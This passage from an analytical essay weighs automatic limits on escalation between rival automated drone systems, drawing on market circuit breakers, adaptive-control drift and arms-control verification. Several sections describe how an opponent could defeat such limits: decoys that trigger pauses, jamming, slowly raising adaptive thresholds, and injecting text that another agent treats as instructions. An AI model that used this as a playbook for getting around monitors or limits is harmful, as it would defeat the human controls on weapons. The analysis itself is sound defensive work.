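The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. Other firms bought E-minis and sold shares at the same time, which spread the selling to the stock market.

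High-frequency traders avoid holding large positions, so they soon began passing the contracts among themselves. According to the CFTC and SEC, in the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of total volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund's program used volume to gauge how much the market could absorb, so this activity made it sell faster.

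This was an amplifying loop, and its gain depended on how often each contract changed hands. The program sold nine contracts for every 100 traded. If each sale led to six trades within the minute, counting the sale itself, the gain would be 0.09 × 6, or 0.54, and volume would settle at a little over twice its normal level. At 12 trades per sale, the gain would be 1.08, and volume would grow until the program ran out of contracts or buyers.

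By 2:45:28, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Buyers in the E-mini market were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts in total, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. At that moment the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the market, automatically paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, soon began to rise, and by 3:08 were almost back to their level before the drop.

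*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains how the pause works. Many traders leave stop orders, instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. CME's software checks whether a chain of these orders would move the price beyond a set limit, which for the E-mini was six index points, or about half a per cent. If so, it blocks all trades for a few seconds but lets traders enter, change or cancel orders, then restarts the market with an auction. The breaker has lead because it acts on the price that the waiting orders would produce.

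### Whether the pause caused the recovery

The regulators establish the order of events, but not what prices would have done without the pause. A slide that the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented later that month reads "Rebound begins with CME Stop Logic functionality", which describes timing. CME Group (2010) went further and said the pause gave traders time to provide the buying the market needed. But CME owns the mechanism, and in the same statement it urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets.

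Its explanation is plausible. The fund's program kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were rising, so the recovery did not depend on the largest seller stopping. The fast traders could not have produced the recovery alone, because Kirilenko and colleagues found that the combined holdings of all the short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the 75,000 for sale. Buyers with more money had to step in, and the five-second pause in trading gave them time to see that the price was unusually low.

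However, a breaker stops trading only after an extreme move, when bargain hunters might be about to buy anyway. If half of all falls this sharp reversed by themselves, a single recovery after a pause would be weak evidence that the pause caused it. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the high-frequency traders responded to price changes the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. Their programs had not malfunctioned, so testing each one under normal conditions would probably have found nothing wrong.

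The pause did not stop trading in individual shares, and some kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

American markets also had a circuit breaker that halted trading in all shares at once, but its lowest threshold was a 10 per cent fall. Even a fall of that size would not have triggered it, because that threshold did not apply after 2:30 in the afternoon.

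### Limits that move and limits that stay

The market-wide breaker had already shown how a fixed limit can become unsuitable. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) recounts its history. In 1988, after the crash of the previous October, the exchanges agreed to stop trading for an hour if the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 250 points in a day, which was then about 12 per cent of the index. As the Dow rose, 250 points became a smaller percentage of it, so the limit became tighter. When the breaker first operated, on 27 October 1997, the trigger had been raised to 350 points, but that was a fall of only 4.5 per cent. After a 30-minute halt, prices fell again and reached the next trigger, at about 7 per cent.

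The SEC approved percentage triggers in 1998 and lowered them in 2012. The current rules compare the S&P 500 with its close on the previous day:

| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7 per cent | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13 per cent | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20 per cent | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

A separate rule for individual shares sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, and exchanges may not carry out trades outside it. The band is 5 per cent either way for most large companies' shares and 10 per cent for most others. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

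This band is an adaptive boundary because it follows the price. A share that loses slightly less than 2 per cent a minute can therefore stay inside a 5 per cent band and still lose about a sixth of its value in ten minutes. The market-wide rule would catch a similar fall in the whole index because it measures from the previous day's close, which does not move. It makes sense to use the band as well, since it responds quickly to a sudden jump.

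### Four halts in March 2020

The 2012 thresholds first halted the whole market at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and trading firms, gives the time of each of the four halts. Each lasted 15 minutes and followed a fall of 7 per cent.

| Date | Trading stopped at | After trading resumed | Fall at the close |
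|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | The index rose a little, then fell | 7.6 per cent |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | It recovered somewhat, then fell | 9.5 per cent |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | It opened lower, recovered, then fell late in the day | 12 per cent |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | It fell further, then rose | 5.2 per cent |

On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped. This does not mean the halts failed, because investors had good reason to sell as the pandemic spread, whereas no news had justified the prices of May 2010. A pause can help reverse a fall caused by the trading itself, but it can't remove the bad news behind other falls. Over the strait, a pause might similarly give people time to discover the faulty shift change, but it would not end a real attack.

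The MWCB Working Group, whose members were judging rules that the exchanges had written, concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without doing harm. The SEC agreed that the halts had worked as designed and had not appeared to do harm, but found the evidence on calming "not conclusive". In 2022 the exchanges' own industry group announced a more favourable study in a press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. According to DerivSource, a financial news site, the study found that on average returns stabilized, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the four halts. Four halts are a small sample, and they all occurred within ten days, while governments and central banks were repeatedly intervening, so it is hard to separate the effect of the circuit breaker from everything else.

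The halts also exposed a mismatch between connected markets. The E-mini had an overnight limit of 5 per cent, which it reached before each of the three morning halts. Investors who wanted to sell at lower prices then had to wait for the stock market to open, and on 16 March the index fell through the 7 per cent threshold within one second of opening. CME later raised the overnight limit to 7 per cent. It also arranged for futures to reopen five minutes before shares after a halt, so that share traders would have a futures price to refer to.

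The mechanics of the halts worked better. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 series of options in time. About 5,000 options trades still went through over the four days, and the exchanges cancelled them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A market-wide breaker may not trip during a serious failure if the failure doesn't move the index. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. A technician had missed one of eight servers when installing new software. The new software reused a signal that had once activated an old trading function, and the missed server still had that function.

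The old function originally counted completed trades so that it could stop once it had filled a customer's order. Engineers moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function. When 212 small orders reached the eighth server, the function therefore kept sending new orders for each one. In 45 minutes it made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 19,000 for every original order. A launch budget over the strait would fail in the same way if an update disconnected the code that counts the drones.

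Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted holdings in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The buying pushed some prices up while the selling pushed others down, so their effects on an index largely cancelled out. Regulators had already introduced a trading pause for individual stocks, but it applied only when a price moved 10 per cent within five minutes, and it did not operate during the first 15 minutes of trading. The New York Stock Exchange later cancelled trades in only six of the stocks.

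The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, which could have stopped the loss almost at once if Knight had connected it to the software that sent orders. If the positions had built up evenly, they would have passed the limit in about a second. Instead, Knight relied on people to watch a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Its systems had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

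The staff then made matters worse while trying to repair the system. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run the old function too. This is an argument for stopping a faulty system before trying to diagnose it. Knight's engineers had no written procedure for when to disconnect.

A rule already required brokers to block orders that exceeded preset financial limits. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but the staff had not considered what would happen if the order-sending software failed. A military could make the same mistake by certifying that a built-in limit exists without testing whether it stops a launch.

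### China's breaker and the magnet effect

China's experience is the best-known case against automatic halts. Its market-wide circuit breaker took effect on 1 January 2016. A 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall ended trading for the day. The index reached both triggers on 4 January, the first trading day. It reached both again on 7 January, hitting the second within about two minutes of the market reopening after the first halt. Trading lasted less than 15 minutes in total that day, and the regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

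Many observers blamed the magnet effect, in which traders hurry to trade before a halt and so bring it closer. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) set out the theory. Investors who would prefer to sell gradually may sell sooner if a halt could stop them from selling, and these early sales can make prices more volatile.

Suppose an investor needs cash by the end of the day. Selling in a hurry would cost her 1 per cent of her shares' value, and a halt until the next day would cost her 5 per cent. She should sell at once if the chance of such a halt is above 20 per cent. When the index is down 5 per cent, she might put that chance at 10 per cent and wait. When the index is down 6.5 per cent, she might put the chance at 40 per cent and sell. Her sale lowers prices a little further, which raises the chance of a halt for everyone else.

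The size of the effect therefore depends on how much a halt costs investors who cannot sell during it. If a 15-minute pause would cost the investor only half a per cent, she would never pay 1 per cent to avoid it, however likely the pause was. China's second trigger closed the market for the day and was only two percentage points below the first. Under the American rules, the first two triggers are six points apart, and only a 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day.

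In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues modelled investors who disagree about what shares are worth. Optimists borrow to buy more, but they don't want to hold borrowed positions through a halt, when they could not adjust them. They reduce these positions as the market nears the threshold that triggers a halt, and prices come to depend more on the pessimists. Volatility therefore rises near the threshold, and so does the chance of reaching it. A halt can still benefit investors overall in the model if much of the trading is irrational speculation.

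Evidence of a magnet effect in actual markets is mixed. Cho and colleagues (2003) found that share prices in Taiwan, which then had a 7 per cent daily limit, accelerated as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence of this at the lower one, so panic selling cannot be the whole explanation. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reaches its limit goes into a short auction and then resumes trading. This contrast fits the idea that a brief interruption gives traders less reason to hurry, although the two markets differ in many other ways.

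In *How effective are trading pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) examined the pauses for individual shares that American exchanges introduced after 2010. They report that pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased afterwards. They also found that traders changed their behaviour when they expected a pause. A halt can therefore help people reassess a situation without calming them.

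The Chinese case doesn't isolate the magnet effect either, because investors were also worried about weak manufacturing, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. After the regulator suspended the breaker, the index still fell by about 5 per cent on 11 January and 6 per cent on 26 January. Neither fall reached 7 per cent, as one would expect if the breaker had had a magnet effect, but two days are too few to settle the matter.

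The American trading halts of March 2020 add little evidence about whether traders sell early when they expect a halt, because three of the four came within six minutes of the opening, after a night of heavy selling. Before the other halt, on 18 March, traders had about two hours to see the threshold approaching. A commander who expects an automatic halt to ground the drones soon could have a similar reason to launch them early.

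### How an exchange differs from a war

Scharre objects that war has no arbiter, but an arbiter is only one of the conditions a trading halt depends on. Most of these conditions can exist within one side's forces, but few exist between rivals.

| Condition | On an exchange | Within A's forces | Between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator who can stop everyone | The exchange stops matching orders | A's command can block launches while its links work | None |
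| A shared clock | Exchanges record the time of every trade | A can synchronize its own machines | Each side keeps its own records |
| An agreed measure | Everyone can see the same index | A can count its own launches exactly | Each side estimates the other's launches |
| Power over participants | Regulators can fine or exclude firms | Officers answer to military law | A treaty that either side can break |
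| A way to undo mistakes | Exchanges can cancel trades | A can recall drones that have not yet fired | Neither side can undo a strike |

An operator has the most control when all the activity passes through one place. CME could pause the E-mini cleanly because all trading in it took place on CME's own system. American shares trade on many exchanges, so the halts of 2020 depended on each exchange receiving and obeying a message. The exchanges share a regulator and rehearse market-wide halts four times a year, yet some options trades were still executed during the halts. Two rival militaries would have no common regulator, and to rehearse a joint halt they would have to show each other how their systems respond.

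An exchange can tolerate such errors because it can compare the recorded times and cancel the late trades. Suppose A and B have agreed to stop launching once 60 extra drones are over the strait. After 12 seconds the total reaches 76, and both programs should pause. If the count reaches B's launchers one second late, another 54 drones may already have taken off. A sees 54 launches after an agreed halt and cannot tell whether B received the count late or cheated. Even if B recalls the drones, A has to decide how to respond before they turn around.

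These gaps matter less for a limit inside one force, such as a launch budget, because A's commanders can order tests, punish officers who bypass the limit and switch off a faulty system. But Knight had comparable authority over its own servers and still failed. Such authority makes a limit possible but does not ensure that anyone connects it properly.

Markets also have a source of damping that a battle lacks. As a price falls, more buyers consider the shares underpriced, and their purchases slow the fall. A pause gives those buyers time to arrive. When more drones gather over the strait, neither side has a similar incentive to send fewer. The nearest equivalent would be officers on both sides with the authority to stop and a line already open between them. The exchanges had such a line in March 2020, a conference call that they opened before each halt and kept open until every share was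 trading again.

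## Whether a limit can be set and kept against an opponent

A limit on automated military systems has to hold against an opponent who studies it, distorts its readings and benefits when it fails. A stock exchange faces less of this when it halts trading, because traders can't easily falsify the index and the exchange gains nothing from a crash. Engineers would need a quantity that rises with escalation, sensors that can measure it under attack, a threshold that rarely trips by mistake, and a way to revise that threshold without letting it creep upward. Each government would also want evidence that the other's limit is real and still switched on.

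### What to measure

Escalation has no equivalent of the air temperature a thermostat controls, which a cheap sensor can measure and which is also what people in the room care about. The possible measures of escalation differ in how precisely a machine can take them and in how much they leave out.

| Quantity | What it tracks well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A's own launches | A's contribution, exactly | Everything B does |
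| Engagements on both sides | The spread of fighting | The difference between a drone and a crewed ship |
| Rate of fire | Exchanges that last seconds | Slow build-ups |
| Alert level | Preparations over hours or days | Anything a government hides |
| Rung on an escalation ladder | The severity of each step | The distance between steps |

If every engagement counts equally, shooting down ten drones over open water adds ten times as much to the total as hitting a crewed frigate with a missile. Designers could give the frigate hit a weight of 50, but an opponent who learns the weights can look for actions that the designers rated too low. If jamming a radar counts for nothing, B can jam every radar on A's coast without raising the total.

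Rate of fire is the closest measure of what goes wrong in a flash war. But a ship defending itself against 20 incoming missiles also fires very fast, and it would be sunk if a limit stopped it from firing. Limits on alert levels suit the slower crisis loop, although each government sets its own alert level and can hide a change.

Escalation ladders describe severity best. In 1965 the American strategist Herman Kahn published one with 44 rungs, from a political crisis to all-out nuclear war. A ladder gives the order of the rungs but not the distance between them, so a program can't calculate a gain from it. One expert might score three successive moves at 100, 200 and 400, while another scores them at 100, 150 and 175. The exchange would be doubling on the first scale but levelling off on the second.

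In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues consider Britain's 2024 rules for military AI stronger than the American directive, but find that both leave open how to define boundaries related to escalation. One side can cap its own launches today, but nobody has a tested numerical limit for escalation between two sides.

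### Measuring it while the opponent interferes

B may want A's reading to be too high or too low. Decoys can trigger a halt that leaves A exposed, while jamming or low flying can hide a real build-up until it is too late. A defence against one kind of deception often makes the other easier. For example, if A has three independent sensors, requiring more of them to agree before its program halts makes a false halt harder to trigger but a real build-up easier to hide.

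| Sensors that must agree | Sensors B must fool to cause a false halt | Sensors B must blind to prevent a real one |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 3 | 1 |

The table assumes that an opponent must deceive each sensor separately. Three radars of the same model may all mistake the same decoy for an aircraft, and then they offer little more protection than one.

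Lost communications make even a count of A's own forces unreliable. Suppose A is allowed 40 extra drones in the air, and ten of them stop reporting. If the software treats silent drones as destroyed, it can launch ten replacements, and A could then have 50 in the air. If it treats them as still flying, B can keep A's numbers down by jamming radios. Counting drones as they launch, and subtracting them only when they land, prevents A from exceeding the limit but makes it more vulnerable to jamming.

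Attribution is slower than either kind of measurement. A witness can see a drone attack but not whether an operator chose the target. A UN report in March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had hunted down retreating soldiers. According to Lawfare, the head of Turkey's defence industries denied that anyone had used the drone this way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology.

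Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, expect AI to make such disputes harder to resolve. Governments usually clear up a misunderstanding by presenting evidence until both accept an explanation. A government whose AI has failed may be unable to explain the failure or promise that it won't happen again. It may even take days to recognize the attack as its own, as happened with OpenAI and Hugging Face. A rule that depends on identifying the attacker is therefore useless in an exchange that lasts seconds, but a cap on A's own response can be applied without knowing who fired.

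### False trips

A monitor that checks once a second makes 86,400 checks a day. If one check in 10,000 wrongly halts the defence, that causes eight or nine false halts a day. If each halt lasts five minutes, the defence is off for about 43 minutes a day. To limit false halts to one a year, the monitor could make only one such error in about 32 million checks.

Engineers can make false halts rare without a perfect sensor by requiring two alarming readings in a row. If errors are independent, two consecutive ones will occur about once in three years. Waiting for the second reading adds another second of lag, which could let one more wave of drones take off over the strait. Errors may not be independent, however, because real faults tend to last. If one error in 100 comes from a fault that persists into the next second, false halts rise to about one every 12 days.

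As with the Patriot's alarms, even rare false halts can outnumber real ones. If a limit trips by mistake once a month and a real runaway occurs once in ten years, a crew will see about 120 false halts for every real one. Many crews would learn to override the limit long before a real runaway occurred.

Industry has long experience of reducing random errors like these, so this part of the problem is solvable. The calculation no longer holds when an opponent causes the errors deliberately, because the opponent will time them to do the most harm.

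### Playing to the threshold

Suppose A's program pauses offensive action for 15 minutes whenever it detects more than 60 extra drones. B can send up 61 cheap decoys and use the pause to fly its real aircraft 50 kilometres across the strait at 200 kilometres an hour. B can exploit a launch budget in a similar way. A's program launches three drones for every two it detects, so 27 decoys are enough to use up a budget of 40.

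A could shorten the pause, keep its defences active throughout, or reduce its response instead of stopping it. It could also require a person to approve a third pause within an hour. Each change would make it less useful for B to provoke a pause, but would also weaken the limit in a real runaway. For example, if a real runaway triggers the limit a third time, the pause has to wait for an officer's approval.

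B may also act just before a limit would stop it, much as traders may sell early when they expect a halt. This incentive depends on how the limit is shared. Under a joint ceiling of 60 extra drones, if B launches 45, A can launch only 15, so each side does better by launching first. Separate ceilings of 30 each allow the same total without the race, since neither side can use up the other's share.

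A's own commanders can game a badly written limit too. If the software allows 40 launches per clock hour, a commander can send 40 at 12:59 and another 40 at 13:00. Counting launches over the previous 60 minutes (a rolling hour) prevents this.

Keeping the threshold secret would make it harder to exploit. If A draws it at random from between 40 and 80, B can't know exactly how many decoys will cause a halt, or how closely it can approach without causing one. But B also can't confirm that A is observing a limit B doesn't know. As a compromise, A could publish the range but hide the exact value. B could then check that A never exceeds 80, but would still have to guess the threshold.

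### When the limit moves with the activity

Fixed limits go out of date, as the stock market's 250-point trigger did, so designers may prefer a boundary that follows recent conditions. If A's software always sets the boundary 20 per cent above the last observed level of activity, and activity rises by 15 per cent at each step, activity can keep rising without ever crossing it.

| Step | Activity | Moving boundary | Fixed limit |
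|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | – | 200 |
| 1 | 115 | 120 | 200 |
| 2 | 132 | 138 | 200 |
| 3 | 152 | 159 | 200 |
| 4 | 175 | 183 | 200 |
| 5 | 201 | 210 | 200 |
| 10 | 405 | 422 | 200 |

Activity quadruples in ten steps without reaching the moving boundary, but it triggers the fixed limit, set at double the starting level, at the fifth step. An opponent who knows the 20 per cent rule can get the software to accept almost any level of activity by increasing it gradually.

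Slower adaptation helps but doesn't solve this. If the software lets its baseline rise by at most 2 per cent a step, growth of 15 per cent trips the boundary at the second step. Growth of 2 per cent a step still passes and doubles the level every 35 steps.

### Why adaptive controllers become unstable

Engineers met a related problem inside the controller itself. An adaptive controller changes its own settings while it operates, typically by a rule of this form:

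rate of change of a setting = adaptation speed × error × measured signal

The setting stops changing as the error shrinks. But if the error persists because of a disturbance the controller can't remove, the setting may keep drifting in one direction.

In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) simulated a controller whose designer had modelled the slow behaviour of a machine but left out a faster, well-damped vibration. The feedback gain started at 0.65. Any amount of corrective feedback is safe in the designer's model, but their equations imply that the full system is unstable at a constant gain above about 17.

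When Rohrs and colleagues added a small oscillating disturbance, the output appeared to settle into a steady ripple, but the gain kept drifting until the controller became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect. The time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remained in the output, so halving that disturbance quadrupled the time. Any persistent disturbance, however small, eventually caused instability. They concluded that the adaptive algorithms of the day were not a serious practical alternative to other methods.

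An opponent can cause such a disturbance on purpose. Suppose A's program has a gain of 0.5 and B's has a gain of 1.5. The product is 0.75, which is below 1, so exchanges die away. A's software adds 0.01 to its gain after each hour in which it detects an unexplained contact, and B sends one decoy an hour. After 17 hours A's gain is 0.67 and the product is just above 1, so the exchange after the next accident will grow, even though anyone watching the strait has seen only decoys.

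The drift can go unnoticed during quiet periods. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes "bursting", in which an adaptive system behaves well for a long time and then suddenly produces large errors. It happens when disturbances are present but the system's inputs vary too little to reveal the correct settings. The settings drift until the system oscillates. The oscillation provides the missing information, so the controller readjusts and the system stabilizes, though another burst may follow. Software that has monitored routine patrols for a year has likewise learned little about a crisis.

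*The X-15 3-65 Accident* describes the loss of the third X-15, an American rocket plane and the only X-15 with adaptive flight control. On 15 November 1967 it went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound, and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's anomalous behaviour in a simulation that included a detailed model of the adaptive controller. The X-15 programme was otherwise largely a success, so the accident is more a warning about conditions the designers had not allowed for than an argument against all adaptation.

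### Remedies for drift

Control engineers have found several remedies since 1983. One is a correction term that pulls each setting back toward a safe value. In the strait, A's software might remove a tenth of the gain's excess above 0.5 every hour. If the software adds 0.01 for every decoy, one decoy an hour pushes the gain no higher than 0.6, where the product with B's 1.5 is 0.9. But two an hour push it to 0.7, where the product is 1.05 and the exchange becomes unstable again.

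A fixed outer limit, within which the software can adapt freely, is harder for an opponent to move. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that such a limit keeps the whole system bounded for a class of cases with a single controlled quantity, including the case Rohrs and colleagues had used. If A caps its gain at 0.6, no number of decoys can raise it further. But A still has to estimate B's gain to choose the limit, since a gain of 1.8 on B's side would bring the product of the two gains to 1.08.

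Annaswamy and Fradkov describe another remedy, varying the system's inputs enough for it to learn the correct settings. The variation has to be large compared with the disturbances. That is reasonable in a factory, where operators can try different speeds, but over the strait A would have to keep provoking B in different ways to find out how B responds.

Human approval of each change adds a check that doesn't depend on the mathematics. But an officer who compares each request only with the current setting may approve ten increases of 15 per cent because each one looks modest. Requests should also show the original setting. The rules must also define which changes need approval. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that Directive 3000.09 requires a review after model updates but doesn't define what makes an update "substantial", or how often to re-evaluate a system that learns continually.

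Guarantees are weakest for neural networks. Annaswamy and Fradkov warned that a network trained for one set of conditions is highly prone to bursting when the conditions change unexpectedly, and they called the analysis of this case an open problem. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) has since proved stability, but only for cases where the error in the model stays below a threshold. A larger network can reduce the error, but it can also lower the threshold. If the error fell from 5 to 3 per cent while the threshold fell from 6 to 2 per cent, the guarantee would no longer apply, even though the controller was more accurate.

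An adaptive boundary is therefore workable today only inside a fixed boundary that people set, an arrangement close to Ashby's scheme. A control barrier function can enforce the fixed boundary on quantities that A controls.

### Testing two systems that neither side will share

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises companies that deploy several AI agents to test them together, even if each has passed its own safety evaluation, because interaction alone can cause failures. Rival armed forces have the same reason to test their systems together, but they won't share their launch programs with each other.

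A can still measure its own response and calculate which rivals it is safe against. If A's gain is 0.5, exchanges die away as long as B's gain is below 2, and if A lowers its gain to 0.25, B's can be anything below 4. The test doesn't require access to B's code, only an upper bound on how strongly B might respond. When A's gain is lower, a looser bound is enough, but A will be more heavily outnumbered if B does respond.

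Several models from 2026 show what separate tests can miss. They concern civilian systems, but the mathematics carries over.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) examines organizations whose AI research speeds up both their own later work and that of their competitors. It finds that a network can be unstable even if every member would be stable alone. Over the strait, suppose each extra drone leads its own side to send 0.5 more on average as escorts, and the other side to send 0.6 more. Either program would stabilize if it responded only to its own drones, but when each also responds to the other's, every extra drone leads to 1.1 more in the next round, so activity grows by 10 per cent a round.

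*Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026) describes two AI agents that manage a mobile phone network. One agent adds spare capacity to keep delays short, and the other removes unused capacity. If their combined gain is above 1 and they act on old observations, they repeat the same cycle of adjustments and never settle. The paper only outlines the proof and leaves systematic tests of different delays to later work.

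*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows the effect of delay more clearly, in a simulation of 240 agents that face delayed punishment. Agents that reacted to a simple threshold were stable in every run without delay, but 96 per cent of their runs ended in runaway once the delay reached eight steps. Agents with a fixed policy, which didn't react at all, never ran away. Agents that learned from past punishments coped better with long delays, but only about 42 per cent of their runs were stable without delay. A military could therefore approve software that was stable on a fast laboratory network but would run away over a slow satellite link. The paper calls its simplified equations a caricature rather than a forecast.

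Agents can also affect each other through words. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes two channels of influence. An agent may become more active because others are active, or it may treat text from another agent as an instruction. An attacker who takes over one agent can then try to persuade the rest. If A's command software includes a language model that reads intercepted messages, a test that feeds the software only drone positions will miss the text channel.

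Engineers also cannot always find a conflict between controllers by reading the code. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) notes that the usual detection methods rely on written rules and dependencies, but AI models may not expose the logic of their decisions. Engineers also cannot inspect a rival system's logic, even if it is simple, because the rival keeps it secret.

The two sides could partly get around the secrecy by sharing their programs' behaviour instead of their code. Each side could bring its program to a neutral site in a sealed computer, with cables that carry only simulated drone positions. Observers could simulate accidents of different sizes and watch whether the exchange died away. If it did, they would know that those two programs behaved well in those scenarios, but not whether either side used the same program at home.

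Sharing simpler secrets might be enough for some purposes. If A and B exchanged only their largest permitted gains, each could check that the product of the two stayed below 1. Neither would have to reveal how its software recognizes a target, but each would have to trust the other's figure.

### Proving that the limit is still there

In nuclear arms control, inspectors could often measure what a treaty banned. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. They write that no similar measurement exists for AI, and that no method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

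A launch limit is much easier to check than a model's future decisions. A could show B's inspectors that its launcher blocks the 41st drone. It is harder to prove that the software has no hidden way around the limit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) lists the need to prove a negative among the main obstacles to verification, along with the conflict between transparency and security. ICRAC (2018), an association of researchers who favour limits on military robots, considers it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous mode.

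Random inspections make cheating riskier. If A has 200 launchers and has removed the limit from 20, inspectors who test ten at random have about a two in three chance of finding at least one of those 20. But a software update could remove the limit from all 200 the day after the inspectors leave.

*AI Verification*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests ways to detect such a change. Inspectors could check which parts of a weapon contain AI chips and what those chips control. After approving the code, they could record its cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from the whole program. Altering even one character of the code would almost certainly change the hash. A monitor on the weapon could also check its electronics' faint radio emissions for signs that the software had changed.

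A hash proves only that a file has not changed. If the ceiling of 40 sits in a separate settings file, an officer can raise it to 400 without changing the approved program. If another program can reach the launcher directly, the approved code may be intact but have no effect, like Knight Capital's unconnected limit. Inspectors would need to check the settings and every path to the launcher, and check them again after each legitimate update. It would be almost impossible for them to keep up with a limit that adapts every hour.

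Records offer a less intrusive check. ICRAC proposes tamper-proof records of each engagement, which a treaty organization could request to verify that a person had controlled the attack. In *Verification Is Possible* (2024), Jürgen Altmann also argues for secure records of attacks by uncrewed vehicles. A similar record of launches could show whether A had ever exceeded 40. It could deter cheating and settle a dispute, but it couldn't stop an exchange in progress, because investigators would read it afterwards. It would also have to resist the kind of faking that investigators found in the Hugging Face transcripts.

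Much of the recent technical work on verification is about large-scale computing and general-purpose AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers activity that uses thousands of AI chips for months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on general-purpose AI and mentions autonomous weapons only as another possible subject for agreements. Its methods include counting chips and rerunning a computation to confirm that it happened as stated. These methods could help verify limits on training a large military model, but they would not detect the launch program over the strait, which could run on a cheap processor.

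Fujimoto and Benz suggest studying whether limits on computing power would reduce the risks of military AI. They expect danger to be more closely linked to computing power in military AI than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis that needs testing. The simplicity of the launch program counts against the hypothesis, at least for runaway escalation.

Researchers also disagree about who should do the checking. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want a standing international forum to write common standards and each government to test its own weapons with its own staff. This would protect secrets and let a government join without trusting anyone. Fujimoto and Benz want several parties to take part in verification, because a rival has little reason to believe a government that certifies itself. Their objection is hard to answer when a limit is meant to reassure an opponent, though self-certification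 would still help a government find its own mistakes.

Political conditions may matter more than any of these methods. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, argues that verification has worked when rivals felt highly vulnerable and had some trust in each other, as they did late in the Cold War, and that these conditions no longer hold. It adds that a military can retask a civilian logistics or surveillance model to select targets. Inspectors who visited only weapons factories would miss such a model.

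Physical limits are the easiest for a rival to check. If A bases only 40 drones within range of the strait, B can look for more with satellites. A would have to bring extra drones in by road, ship or air, which takes hours or days and may be visible, whereas it could change a software limit with an update. Small drones are easy to hide in ordinary trucks and containers, so a limit like this works better for large aircraft and missile launchers. It is also riskier for A than a software limit, because 40 drones near the strait may be too few if a real attack comes.
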